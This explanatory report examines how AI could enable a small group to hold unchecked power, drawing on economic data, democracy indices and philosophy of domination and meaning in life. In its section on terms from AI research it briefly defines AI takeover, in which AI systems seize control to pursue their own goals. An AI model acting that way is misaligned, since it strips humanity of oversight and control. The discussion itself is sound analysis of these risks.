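# Extreme Concentration of Power Through AI and Other Advanced Technology: The Threat to Human Flourishing and Meaning

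## What does extreme concentration of power mean, and how spread out is power today?

Power is extremely concentrated when a very small group of people makes nearly all important decisions about the future and nobody can check that group. No group has ever had such power over the whole world. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up the idea because AI could do work that rulers, generals and company owners have so far needed other people to do. A leader with enough capable machines would have less reason to keep the support of soldiers, officials, workers or voters. This worry applies even if the machines do exactly what their owners want.

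### Power and its concentration

Discussions of power usually start with the German sociologist Max Weber, who defined it as the probability that one actor within a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Stead and Hobbs adapt this definition for AI in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. They define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist.

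The newer definition leaves out the social relationship. In Weber's definition, there is always someone else who obeys or refuses. A person whose machines could build factories and fight wars would have power in the newer sense even if no human took orders from them. This report uses the newer sense, in which power is the ability to bring about the outcomes one wants, including against the resistance of others. Power can be economic, political or military, and Stead and Hobbs add epistemic power, meaning control over what people know and believe.

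Power is more concentrated when fewer people decide, when they decide over more, and when they are freer from checks and balances. Checks and balances are the laws, institutions and practical dependencies that let some people limit what others do with power. The practical dependencies are easy to overlook. A president depends on an army that might refuse an order, and an employer depends on workers who might strike. Both dependencies are checks, whether or not a constitution mentions them.

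Concentration of power is extreme only when all three measures are close to their limits at once. The few people who set interest rates at a central bank make decisions that affect millions, but a legislature can rewrite their mandate. A village headman may answer to nobody and still control very little.

People disagree about how close the world is to extreme concentration of power. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world. Its *Extreme power concentration* defines it as a small number of people having the power to make "all of the important decisions about the future". By that definition, a group that seized one government, even the most powerful one, would not yet qualify, because no single institution makes all of those decisions today.

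Under Stead and Hobbs's narrower definition, AI must enable a single actor or small group to acquire power, the actor must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Read strictly, this excludes a group that held total power but had not yet used it against anyone. It also excludes a world dictatorship that collapsed after ten years, which could do enormous damage in that time. Whether concentrated power would last is a question for evidence, and it is harder to investigate if permanence is part of the definition. The broader definition given at the start therefore seems more useful.

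### Wealth, monopoly and dictatorship

Great wealth is a source of power, but a very unequal distribution of wealth is not yet an extreme concentration of power. A fortune held in shares is worth only what other people will pay for them, and its owner cannot levy taxes or order arrests. Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the car maker Tesla, became the first person worth more than $1 trillion in June 2026. His fortune then fell from $1.32 trillion to $957 billion between 16 and 24 June because SpaceX's share price dropped (Burleigh, *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again*, 2026).

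A near-complete monopoly can still cover only one market. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced computer chips, according to Stead and Hobbs. This gives it considerable influence over who gets chips and at what price. But TSMC cannot write Taiwan's laws or command its army, and it depends on its customers for its business.

Ordinary dictatorship comes closer to extreme concentration, since one person or party may control the courts, the press and the police of a whole country. But the political scientist José Kaire (2026) argues in *Strong economies, strongman leaders* that a dictator surrounded by strong party officials and military officers must keep their support, because they might stage a coup. In Cuba, one of Kaire's cases, the Communist Party's role grew under Raúl Castro, and the military secured economic privileges that depend less on the leader's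 whims. Ordinary Cubans have little say in how the country is run, but the leader does not decide alone either, and he has no authority outside Cuba.

### Terms from AI research

An AI is aligned if it reliably does what the people controlling it intend, whether or not their intentions are good. Some writers instead use "aligned" to mean that an AI has good values. The first meaning is more useful for thinking about power because it makes clear that a perfectly aligned system would serve a tyrant as reliably as it would serve anyone else.

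In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control to pursue their own goals rather than any human's. This is the better-known danger, and alignment is the proposed remedy, but alignment does not stop people from misusing AI that obeys them. 80,000 Hours treats the two dangers separately, though it acknowledges that they overlap. Many scenarios involve some of both, and some conditions that would let misaligned AI systems seize power would also let the humans in charge of AI systems do so.

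Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly all intellectual work. One possible route to it is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, making progress very fast. Each generation would be better than the last at designing its successor, so the first developer to reach this stage might pull far ahead of everyone else. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that an intelligence explosion might not happen, or might fizzle out soon enough for competitors to catch up.

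Compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems, is expensive. Three companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) control more than two-thirds of the world's supply, according to Stead and Hobbs. Open-weight models help to spread power because their developers publish the parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's behaviour, so anyone with the hardware can run them. But these models are of limited use to people who cannot get the compute.

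As of late 2026 there is no superintelligence in this sense, though AI already outperforms leading experts at some kinds of work. The strongest models carry out long tasks autonomously, individually or in large teams, and often complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. At the leading AI companies, they write most of the code and do a growing part of the research, the activity that would drive an intelligence explosion. Their performance remains uneven, and the methods for aligning them are imperfect.

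### How output and wealth are distributed

The largest national economy accounts for about a quarter of what the world produces. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a chart of October forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), puts world output for 2026 at $128 trillion and that of the United States at $32.64 trillion, or 25.5%. China follows with $21.55 trillion, about 17%. (80,000 Hours wrote that no country earns more than a quarter of the total. On these figures that is now very slightly out of date.)

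Those shares use market exchange rates, which are a fair guide to what a country can buy abroad. Economists often prefer purchasing power parity, which corrects for the same haircut or kilo of rice costing less in some countries than in others. This changes which country ranks first. For 2025, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) gives China 19.6% of world output on this basis, the United States 14.6% and India 8.2%. No country comes near half of world output on either measure. Output is only a rough stand-in for power. It is a poor guide to a country's nuclear weapons or to how much of the economy its government can direct.

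Companies are far smaller. 80,000 Hours calculated that the revenue of Walmart, the American retailer it took as the largest company by revenue, equals 0.6% of world output ($680 billion out of $110 trillion). Using the IMF's more recent figure of $118.2 trillion for 2025 barely changes this. If anything, the method overstates Walmart's weight, since much of a shop's revenue goes to the suppliers who made the goods.

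Personal fortunes have grown quickly. When 80,000 Hours wrote its profile, the three richest men in the world had around $1 trillion between them, while more than 800 million people lived on less than $3 a day. By 1 December 2026 the top three had about $1.5 trillion. *Forbes* put Musk at $890 billion, Jeff Bezos of Amazon at $377 billion and Larry Page of Google at $244 billion, according to InternetUA's *Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the ranking. The ten richest people had $2.8 trillion. All ten are American citizens, so a single government could tax or regulate every one of them.

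Even the largest of these fortunes is small compared with the world economy. Musk's $890 billion equals about 0.7% of one year's world output, and even this overstates his economic power, since he could spend the money only once while the world produces its output again every year. The very rich also don't form a single bloc, and many of them are Musk's competitors. Scripps News reported that *Forbes* counted more than 3,400 billionaires in its 2026 list, worth over $20 trillion in total. Musk topped that list with $839 billion, about 4% of the total.

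### How many people live in democracies

The most detailed figures on political power come from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a University of Gothenburg institute that rates political systems using the work of more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) sorts the world's governments at the end of 2025 into four types. An electoral democracy has free, fair and recurring elections, and the freedoms of speech and association that make them meaningful. A liberal democracy also has a legislature and courts that effectively check the executive, and equal civil liberties under the law. Electoral autocracies hold elections that fall short of the democratic standard, and closed autocracies do not let voters choose between parties for the highest offices.

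| Type of government | Countries | People | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | 31 | 0.6 billion | 7% |
| Electoral democracy | 56 | 1.6 billion | 19% |
| Electoral autocracy | 57 | 3.8 billion | 46% |
| Closed autocracy | 35 | 2.3 billion | 28% |

About 2.2 billion people live in a democracy of some kind, and six billion, or 74% of humanity, do not. In 2005 the split was even. These figures rest on expert judgments, some of them close calls, so Nord and colleagues put the number of democracies between 74 and 95. The classification of India matters most. V-Dem rates it as an electoral autocracy, and it has about 18% of the world's people, so counting it as a democracy would lower the share living under autocracy to about 56%.

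The trend depends less on any single country. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries that are becoming more authoritarian, up from 12 in 2005, and only 18 that are becoming more democratic. The 44 are home to 3.4 billion people, a record 41% of the world's population. They include democracies whose standards have slipped, such as Italy and the United Kingdom, as well as autocracies that have become harsher, so not all of those people live under dictators. The level of democracy, averaged across people rather than countries, is back to where it was in 1978.

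V-Dem also weights its index by the size of each economy, which roughly shows how much of the world's economic power is under democratic control. By this measure, democracy peaked in 2000 and has since fallen by more than 36%. The United States accounts for a sharp drop between 2024 and 2025. Nord and colleagues no longer class it as a liberal democracy, which it had been for over 50 years, and they describe President Trump's second term as a rapid concentration of powers in the presidency. Their score for the legislature's ability to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in more than a century.

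The same assessment finds that the electoral side of American democracy is stable so far. The president of the world's largest economy (at market exchange rates) thus faces weaker opposition from Congress than any predecessor in a hundred years, but still has to contend with elections at home. Abroad, the president has to contend with a Chinese government that answers to different people and governs an economy two-thirds the size of America's.

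## What harm could a few people with unchecked power do to everyone else?

Nobody has ruled the whole world without checks, so the evidence about what such rulers would do comes from single countries and philosophy. People who fear extreme concentration of power give four main reasons. The rulers might be tyrants. Even good rulers would have everyone else at their mercy. In a world run by a few people, moral mistakes might go unnoticed. Such a world might also fall far short of the best achievable future. Not all of these reasons apply to a kind ruler.

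### Tyranny

The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, killed about a quarter of the country's people, according to 80,000 Hours. Its leaders emptied the cities, abolished money and forced people to farm. Many victims died of hunger, exhaustion and disease, and the regime executed many others. A small committee made the decisions, and no court, newspaper or election could stop it. 80,000 Hours argues that democracy usually prevents this because a government needs much of the population to support its general direction.

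Whether a future ruling group would behave like this depends partly on who gets into it. 80,000 Hours thinks that people willing to seize power are likely to have other bad traits. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues more broadly in *Challenges to Creating an Egalitarian Society* (2024) that hierarchies of power corrupt the people at the top and often select "sociopaths and narcissists" for the highest positions. Both claims are judgments rather than measurements, and they are more plausible for some routes to power than for others. A general who plots a coup has chosen to risk other people's lives for power. Leading a company to victory in a technological race shows ambition but not necessarily cruelty, and inheriting power shows neither.

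80,000 Hours relies on the idea that power corrupts by removing the penalties for behaving badly, rather than by changing people's characters. A ruler who needs nobody's support loses nothing by breaking promises or setting aside other people's interests, and would be tempted to do so whenever they became inconvenient. Even someone of ordinary decency could give in, because they would have to resist the temptation every time for as long as they ruled.

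There is a serious argument that rulers with unchecked power might do less harm than this. Much repression is defensive, and a ruler who was certain of staying in power would gain nothing by torturing dissidents. Generosity might also become very cheap. World output in 2026 is about $15,000 per person. If AI multiplied output a hundredfold, the rulers could give everyone that much each year and keep 99% of the total. 80,000 Hours raises both the security and abundance points but doesn't find them especially persuasive.

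The reply shows that tyranny isn't inevitable, but a ruler with no reason to repress people would also have no selfish reason to look after them. Even if helping them were cheap, the ruler would have to want to do it. Giving $3 a day to each of the 800 million people who now live on less than that would cost under $900 billion a year, or 0.7% of world output. The world has been able to afford this for years and hasn't done it. A secure ruler could also still harm people for ideological reasons, which drove much of what the Khmer Rouge did. And members of a ruling group could be safe from the public and still fear one another.

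### How governments treat the people they answer to

The best-known evidence that accountability saves lives is the economist Amartya Sen's observation that no substantial famine has ever struck an independent democracy with a fairly free press. Sen argued that rulers don't go hungry themselves, so they need another reason to act. Elections give them one, and newspapers report where people are starving.

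Sen compared cases rather than running a statistical test. In China, roughly 30 million people died in the famine of 1958–61 (estimates vary widely) while local officials reported harvests that didn't exist and no opposition or free press could contradict them. India suffered famines until the last years of British rule, including one in Bengal in 1943 that killed up to three million people, but none on that scale after independence. Britain was a democracy in 1943, but Bengalis could not vote its government out. This suggests that elections protect the people who take part in them, not everyone an elected government rules.

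Critics of Sen point to Malawi in 2002, where at least several hundred people died of hunger under an elected government. Whether this case counts against him depends largely on how one defines famine and democracy. Sen also stressed that Indian democracy did far less about everyday undernourishment, which makes less dramatic news than famine.

Statistical research on health has produced similarly uneven results. The review *What Democracy Does . . . And Does Not Do*, which draws on more than fifty analyses, concludes that democracies have significantly lower rates of infant and child death, but reports no such advantage for child malnutrition, diarrhoea prevention or immunisation. Some researchers doubt even the finding on deaths. Democracy Action Lab's *The influence of democracy on health outcomes* (2026) describes the work of one of them, Ross, who used surveys from 45 developing countries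 and found that richer households benefited more from public health services than poorer ones under every type of government. Ross attributes the worldwide fall in child deaths mainly to rising incomes and cheap health technology.

The effect of democracy on prosperity is hard to measure because countries that become democracies differ from those that don't, and they often make the change during a slump, so any recovery can look like a benefit of democracy. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) tries to correct for this using data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, which include 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it. Its main model accounts for each country's fixed characteristics and its recent output, including the slump. By this estimate, a country that became a democracy had about 20% higher output per person 25 years later than it would otherwise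 have had. A second method gave a gain of about 25%. It used regional waves of democratisation to predict which countries would change, because a wave among a country's neighbours is less likely to depend on that country's own economic prospects.

In a 2019 comment also titled *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Eberhardt found that the original paper's result was fragile. For some of the methods, dropping between 3% and 8% of the observations made it statistically insignificant. In *Democracy, growth, heterogeneity, and robustness* (2022), Eberhardt let the effect differ from country to country and found an average gain of about 10%, which held up when the sample changed.

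*The Political U* (Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio, 2026) sorts about 170 countries into democracies, autocracies and hybrid regimes, which combine features of both, and follows them from 1960 to 2024. Output per person was about 20% lower in hybrid regimes than in either democracies or autocracies. One explanation is that an autocrat who controls a whole economy wants it to grow, while competing elites each take what they can. On this evidence, fear of poverty is a weak reason to oppose an all-powerful ruler, at least one whose income still depends on other people's work.

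All of these estimates deserve caution. Researchers have published more than 1,100 cross-national studies of democracy's effects since 2000. Doucette (2025), in *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?*, used simulations to test whether such studies could detect an effect. Those that follow countries over time can detect only very strong effects, so a null result is weak evidence that democracy has no effect. Lindberg, Lundstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Economic, Human Development, and Climate Impacts of Democracy*, reviewed the work published since 2010, taking the quality of the studies into account. They conclude that democracy improves growth, health, gender equality and peace, but that the findings on inequality, poverty, corruption and education are mixed or null.

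The average benefits of democracy look real but moderate. The argument from tyranny depends more on the worst cases, which an average hides. Even Democracy Action Lab, which sees no intrinsic economic advantage in democracy, notes that growth tends to be less volatile in democracies. Autocracies have included both Singapore and the Khmer Rouge's Cambodia. People could flee Cambodia, and a Vietnamese invasion drove the Khmer Rouge from power. If one group ruled the world, people would have no other country to flee to, and no other country could invade to remove that group.

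### Domination

In *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, an interview with Yascha Mounk, the philosopher describes a Roman slave whose master is so gentle and gullible that the slave can do almost anything he likes. The Romans still considered such a slave unfree, because he could act as he wished only if his master let him. On a rival view, which Pettit traces to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, the slave would be free because nobody actually interferes with him. Pettit also gives the example of the Stamp Act, a British tax on the American colonies. Parliament repealed it in the 1760s but declared that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished, so the colonists still had a master even though they no longer had to pay the tax.

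In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) calls this condition domination. Someone dominates a person's choice if they have the power to interfere with it more or less at will, even if they never do. Interfering means removing one of the options, replacing it (for instance by attaching a penalty), deceiving the person about it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. Domination is clearly objectionable when it affects basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house, associating with others and managing one's own affairs. By Pettit's test, people have enough protection, even if it isn't perfect, when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

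A group with unchecked power over the world would fail this test with everybody, whether or not people knew about the group. Citizens might vote, argue and believe they lived in a democracy while a few people controlling the most powerful AI could overrule any decision. By Pettit's definition, those few would already dominate the rest, provided they knew they had the power.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that the definition covers too much. Any large enough group of neighbours could gang up on anyone, so everyone would always be dominated, no constitution could help, and concentrated power would pose no special threat of domination. Pettit replies that having a power is different from being able to acquire it. Neighbours who could band together are not yet an agent capable of interfering, whereas the master already is. Hostile customers in a café, however, do dominate a newcomer if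 each knows that the others would back him up. Pettit's reply works well for a group that already controls an army of machines, but it is less clear what he should say about a company that could build one within months.

Kolodny's own objection is to inferiority, meaning ranking below another person. In Pettit's summary, this requires not only unequal power but also that the stronger person use or welcome the power, or that the weaker person submit to it. Only individual people, not institutions, can be superior in this way. Kolodny also finds inequalities less objectionable when they are limited or easy to escape. Both Pettit and Kolodny would therefore object to a visible world ruler, whose power would be unlimited and inescapable. Pettit would also object to a ruler who stayed hidden and never used or welcomed the power, but Kolodny would have little reason to.

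Anderson ties the same concern to equality, arguing that in a society of equals nobody has arbitrary power over others. Power is arbitrary when the people subject to it cannot hold its owner to account. By this standard, communist states were grossly unequal however evenly they distributed goods, because party leaders dominated everyone else. The same objection applies to the promise of abundance, because even if rulers paid everyone a large, identical income, the recipients still could not demand reasons from them or replace them.

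It is hard to say how much it matters if a ruler could interfere in people's lives but doesn't. People would fear such a ruler partly because he might change his mind, and that fear should grow with the likelihood of interference. Pettit separates this fear from the objection to being in someone's power at all. If the ruler were certain never to interfere, only that objection would remain, and some people would feel they had nothing left to complain about. Others would find permanent dependence humiliating, and it might also take away some of the meaning they find in their lives. Even so, domination by a gentle ruler seems much less bad than hunger or massacre.

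### Diversity and moral progress

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that because people are fallible, a society needs "experiments of living." When people live in different ways, others can see the results. If a small group chose one way of life for everyone, it would lose that evidence and might never learn that it had chosen badly.

Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, applies this idea to the abolition of slavery. After slavery ended, Haiti, Jamaica and the United States had to work out what free labour meant. By disputing the terms, freed people changed how their societies understood freedom. Anderson concludes that experiments are more likely to correct moral bias when everyone they affect can help set them up and interpret them. Argument alone had achieved much less. According to Anderson (2015), American abolitionists who appealed to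 principles such as the Golden Rule made little headway against biases rooted in racism and inequality. If this is right, a ruler who had excellent advisers but did not have to listen to anyone else would be poorly placed to notice an injustice, especially one that benefited the ruler.

The history of slavery also suggests what permanent rule could have frozen in place. Three hundred years ago very few people thought slavery wrong, as Anderson points out in an interview. Had the rulers of 1726 been able to fix the world's laws for good, slavery would probably still be legal. Women would have no vote, and many countries would still punish people for heresy. A ruling group that took over today would have blind spots of its own, and by their nature it is hard to say what they are. (The treatment of farm animals is a common guess.)

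The historian Christopher Brown doubts that the abolition of slavery was inevitable. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argues that people in many civilisations questioned slavery, but only one lasting campaign against it ever began, in eighteenth-century Britain. If abolition had been inevitable, one would expect several independent campaigns. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since the British campaign spread so widely that later ones had little chance to arise independently.

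However, spreading power out does not guarantee moral progress. The autonomy of the American states protected slavery for decades, while Britain's Royal Navy, the strongest in the world, used force to suppress the Atlantic slave trade. A well-meaning world ruler might have ended the trade sooner. 80,000 Hours accepts that rulers who cared about what was right could even lead to more moral reflection than there would otherwise be, though it would draw on a narrow range of experience. But the same navy had protected British slave ships until a public campaign helped to change Parliament's mind, which required people outside the government to have some influence over it.

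Mill's career shows why it is risky to rely on wise rulers. Few Victorians thought harder about freedom, but he worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which governed much of India. He also wrote in *On Liberty* that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians", as long as the aim was to improve them. If Mill had designed the world for all time, it might still have colonies.

### The loss of the best futures

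A future without atrocities could still be much worse than it might have been. *Better Futures*, a series of essays by the philosopher William MacAskill (2025), starts from this idea and distinguishes two ways to improve humanity's prospects. Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, for example through extinction or an AI takeover. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if that loss doesn't happen, as a share of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve.

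The expected value of the future is the chance of survival multiplied by the value of the future if we survive. MacAskill's illustration uses an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of the best feasible one, numbers he describes as close to his own views. Removing all risk to survival would raise the expected value by 2% of the best feasible value (20 percentage points × 10%). Making the future as good as possible without changing the risk would raise it by 72% (80% × 90 percentage points), a gain 36 times as large.

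The ratio changes enormously with the inputs. The first two rows below use MacAskill's numbers, and the others apply the same arithmetic to more optimistic guesses about the future.

| Chance of survival | Value of the future if humanity survives | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
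| 80% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| 80% | 90% | 18% | 8% | 0.4 |

The comparison therefore depends on whether a surviving humanity would waste most of its potential. The claim that it would assumes that the value of whole futures can be measured on a single scale, which many philosophers would dispute, and that the best futures are far better than merely pleasant ones. MacAskill suggests that a "common-sense utopia", a world like ours with abundance and without its most obvious flaws, might be worth only a small fraction of the best feasible future. Someone who would be satisfied with such a utopia has little reason to accept the 10% figure. The comparison also leaves out how hard each problem is to solve, which MacAskill considers the strongest argument against prioritizing flourishing.

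MacAskill thinks a near-best future is a narrow target, but he and his co-author Fin Moorhouse suggest that humanity might hit it even if only some people had the right values, provided they could bargain with everyone else. Concentrated power would make it less likely that any of those people had a say. Suppose one person in a thousand had such values. A world of 8.3 billion people would contain 8.3 million of them, enough to bargain for a good deal if power were widely spread. A ruling group of ten people chosen at random would have only a 1% chance of including even one. Rulers don't come to power at random, but Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason why people with the right moral views would be more likely to win a contest of force.

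This is the most speculative of the four arguments, and it can prove only a limited amount about concentrated power, because MacAskill's 10% is an estimate for the future in general, including futures in which power stays spread out. If it is correct, a world of many competing powers would probably waste most of its potential too, and concentration could destroy only what such a world would have achieved. A single ruler with exactly the right values might even do better, but getting that ruler would take a lot of luck. MacAskill prefers to keep many moral views alive and many futures open, arguing that nobody yet knows what the best future looks like.

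### If the ruler is kind

A benevolent ruler is at least possible. 80,000 Hours suggests that someone might take power reluctantly, because rivals were racing to build unsafe AI and one person's rule seemed the lesser evil. That person might be kind and stay kind.

If the rulers are kind, the argument from tyranny loses most of its force, because it rests on a prediction that rulers will behave badly. Kind rulers can still make terrible mistakes when nobody dares to bring them bad news, and their successors may not be kind. The argument from domination keeps its full force because it doesn't depend on how rulers behave.

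A kind ruler could tolerate thousands of different ways of life, which partly answers the argument about moral progress, but the ruler would still decide which lessons from them should shape the law. Under MacAskill's assumptions, reaching the best futures would require a ruler who is right about what matters or who lets others correct them, and kindness guarantees neither. People who reject those assumptions may find a kind ruler's world good enough.

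A ruler who also wanted to end the domination would have to give up unchecked power by creating courts, elections and rivals strong enough to overrule the ruler. This has happened on a small scale in Bhutan. King Jigme Singye Wangchuck, who made his people's happiness an official goal, handed over most of his executive powers in 1998 and prepared the country for elections that many of his subjects did not want. But in the early 1990s, during his reign, around 100,000 Nepali-speaking people fled or were forced out of the country, and they could not vote him out.

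## Could people lose meaning in life even if their rulers treated them well?

A kind ruler with unchecked power could keep everyone fed, healthy and entertained. People might still lose something important if their lives became less meaningful. Whether that would happen depends on what makes a life meaningful, and many philosophers think a happy life can have very little meaning.

### What makes a life meaningful

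The philosopher Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, begins with things people do for reasons other than self-interest or duty. She visits her brother in hospital, though he is irritable and the room is depressing. She stays up all night sewing her daughter a butterfly costume, though morality doesn't require it. She does these things out of love, and she thinks people who love philosophy, the cello or a garden act for the same kind of reason. In her view, such reasons give lives their meaning.

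In Wolf's short definition, meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". A person has to care about something worth caring about and engage with it actively, for instance by creating, protecting or honouring it. On this view, happily doing crosswords all day doesn't give life meaning because crosswords aren't worth that much devotion, and neither does only admiring good things from a distance, which is too passive. Wolf (2010), in the book of the same title, adds that the person must be "able to do something about it or with it".

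In an earlier essay, Wolf also required some success for a life to be meaningful. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) list three characters who don't meet her requirements: the Blob, who isn't actively engaged in anything; the Useless, whose projects have no value; and the Bankrupt, whose valuable projects fail. One of Wolf's examples of the Bankrupt is a scientist whose work becomes pointless because someone else announces the same medical breakthrough a few weeks earlier.

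The Greek myth of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone uphill forever, illustrates how someone could be happy without having a meaningful life. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that the gods took pity on Sisyphus and made him love rolling stones. Taylor thought this would give his life as much meaning as any life can have. Wolf disagrees, because Sisyphus would still achieve nothing of value. A ruler with good enough drugs or entertainment could make a whole population love pointless activities in the same way. Taylor's view implies that these people would have no complaint, whereas Wolf's implies that they would have a serious one even if none of them noticed. A difficulty with Wolf's view is that somebody has to judge which activities are worthwhile, and she denies that people are always the best judges of their own.

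### The argument from lost agency

Wolf was writing about individual lives and not about governments, but her account can support an argument against extreme concentration of power:

1. A life has more meaning when a person's choices and efforts make a difference to something worthwhile.
2. Many people make such a difference in public life, for example by campaigning for a law, serving on a school board or building up a trade union.
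3. If a very small group makes nearly all important decisions and nobody can check it, other people's efforts in public life succeed only when the group lets them.
4. Private projects, such as running a theatre or raising a family in a particular faith, also continue only as long as the group lets them.
5. Comfort doesn't restore the ability to make a difference, so even well-treated people would have lost some meaning.

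The second step need not exaggerate how much influence people have now, because people usually make a difference together. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2012), in *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?*, estimated that an American voter in 2008 had on average a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the presidential election. If only decisive acts counted, democracy would add very little to most people's lives, but contributions to a shared effort can count too. In 1792 roughly 400,000 Britons signed petitions against the slave trade. Hardly any single signature mattered, but a person who signed could reasonably regard the trade's abolition in 1807 as partly their own achievement.

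A kind ruler might read petitions too, and even grant them. The third step is therefore compatible with people having some influence, as a good adviser has over a king, but they would lose the power to make the ruler comply. They might also stop being consulted, because a ruler with superintelligent AI would have little need of anyone else's opinion.

The fourth step is weaker. A theatre company's work doesn't become meaningless just because the landlord could close the building. Pettit objects to the mere possibility of interference, which he calls domination, but meaning seems to depend more on what actually happens. But some projects do lose much of their point if they need a ruler's permission, such as a newspaper that can criticise the government only when the government doesn't mind. People may also hesitate to start work that takes decades, such as founding a university, if one person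 could end it by changing their mind.

On Wolf's account, comfort can't replace agency, but it can free people to use the agency they still have. A mother who now works two jobs might gladly give up her vote for more time with her children, and her life might become more meaningful overall. The argument shows that people would lose one source of meaning, but not that everyone would be worse off on balance. The loss would mostly affect people who care about shaping their societies.

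### Losing work and losing power

People could lose their work and their political power separately, though discussions of AI and meaning often treat the two as one change. AI could do all the necessary work in a well-functioning democracy, or a few people could hold all the power in a country where everybody has a job. The table shows what would remain in each case.

| Human work | Power | Sources of meaning that remain | What people would lack |
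|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Spread out | Work, public life, relationships, faith, private projects | Nothing in principle, though many people have dull jobs and little influence |
| Necessary | Concentrated | Work, relationships, faith, permitted private projects | A say in public life |
| Unnecessary | Spread out | Public life, relationships, faith, private projects | The sense that others need their work |
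| Unnecessary | Concentrated | Relationships, faith, permitted private projects | Both a say in public life and the sense that others need their work |

Today's democracies roughly fit the first row, and ordinary dictatorships come close to the second. A doctor in a dictatorship can't vote the government out, but she knows her patients need her. Being needed is a large source of meaning that doesn't depend on politics, but she would lose it if the world no longer needed human doctors.

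Writers on AI and meaning have mostly imagined a world where work is unnecessary and power is spread out, or at least not abused. In *Automation and Utopia*, the philosopher Danaher (2019) welcomes the end of necessary work, arguing that work is bad for most people most of the time, including many who think they enjoy it. But he worries about automation spreading beyond the economy, a concern he had already set out in *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2016). Machines could then leave people with nothing to achieve, make the world harder to understand, monopolise people's attention and manipulate them. They could also turn people into what he calls moral patients, who receive benefits but no longer bring about change.

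Danaher considers two remedies. People could merge with machines to stay relevant, but he thinks this is risky and less attractive than it looks. He prefers the second remedy, in which people retreat to virtual worlds and pursue their goals there. That remedy depends heavily on who runs the computers. Players who controlled their own worlds could build things that lasted, but a small group that controlled all the computers could rewrite or delete anyone's life's work. People would then be more exposed to their rulers in a virtual world than in the physical one.

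Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, supposes that superintelligence arrives safely and that people govern it well, leaving a world in which human effort has no practical purpose. Hammerton's (2024) review explains that Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. Shallow redundancy means that nobody needs a job, and Bostrom thinks a culture could deal with that by teaching people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation. Deep redundancy means that even self-improvement becomes pointless, because tiny robots could exercise a person's body during sleep and AI could edit new knowledge into the brain.

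In *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom describes what might be left. People would still feel pleasure and appreciate beauty. They could also give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to get a ball into a hole using only a club. Other purposes would be more natural. If a friend wants something you have made yourself, no machine can supply it, and a tradition may die out unless people carry it on themselves. Bostrom suspects that there are many subtle values of this kind, which we overlook because of today's emergencies.

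Hammerton notes that this may not satisfy the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who thinks a meaningful life has to produce value. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating the good might be enough. Wolf's account falls between the two. Appreciation alone is too passive for her, but honouring a tradition or making something for a friend would count as active engagement.

Bostrom's reasoning about friends and traditions also applies to politics, which could become one of the most important purposes left in a world without work. AI might draft a better constitution than any human could, but if citizens want to live under laws they have chosen together, they have to choose those laws themselves. Many people might leave this to AI too, some of them gladly. But a ruling group with unchecked power would take the option away from everyone, when people had few other ways to be useful. Bostrom says in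 the interview that his book sets the problem of governance aside, so his cautious optimism doesn't extend to rule by such a group.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also treats purpose and power separately. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he writes that meaning "comes mostly from human relationships and connection, not from economic labor". He spends plenty of time swimming and playing video games, and when he tries to get better at a game, it doesn't much matter to him that someone else is far better. He expects that people will still be able to spend years on difficult projects, much as they now do research or found companies. But he discusses meaning only after assuming that liberal democracy has become the dominant form of government.

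In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls finding purpose "a matter of attitude" and says society must stop tying self-worth to economic value. He is more worried about power. If the economy no longer needs ordinary citizens, he argues, they may lose their influence over government to a few very rich people. He also imagines AI systems that tell people what to do and say at every moment, giving them good lives without freedom or pride in what they accomplish. He doesn't discuss what would happen to purpose if citizens had already lost their influence. Friendship and swimming would probably remain sources of purpose, but founding a company might not if it threatened the people in charge.

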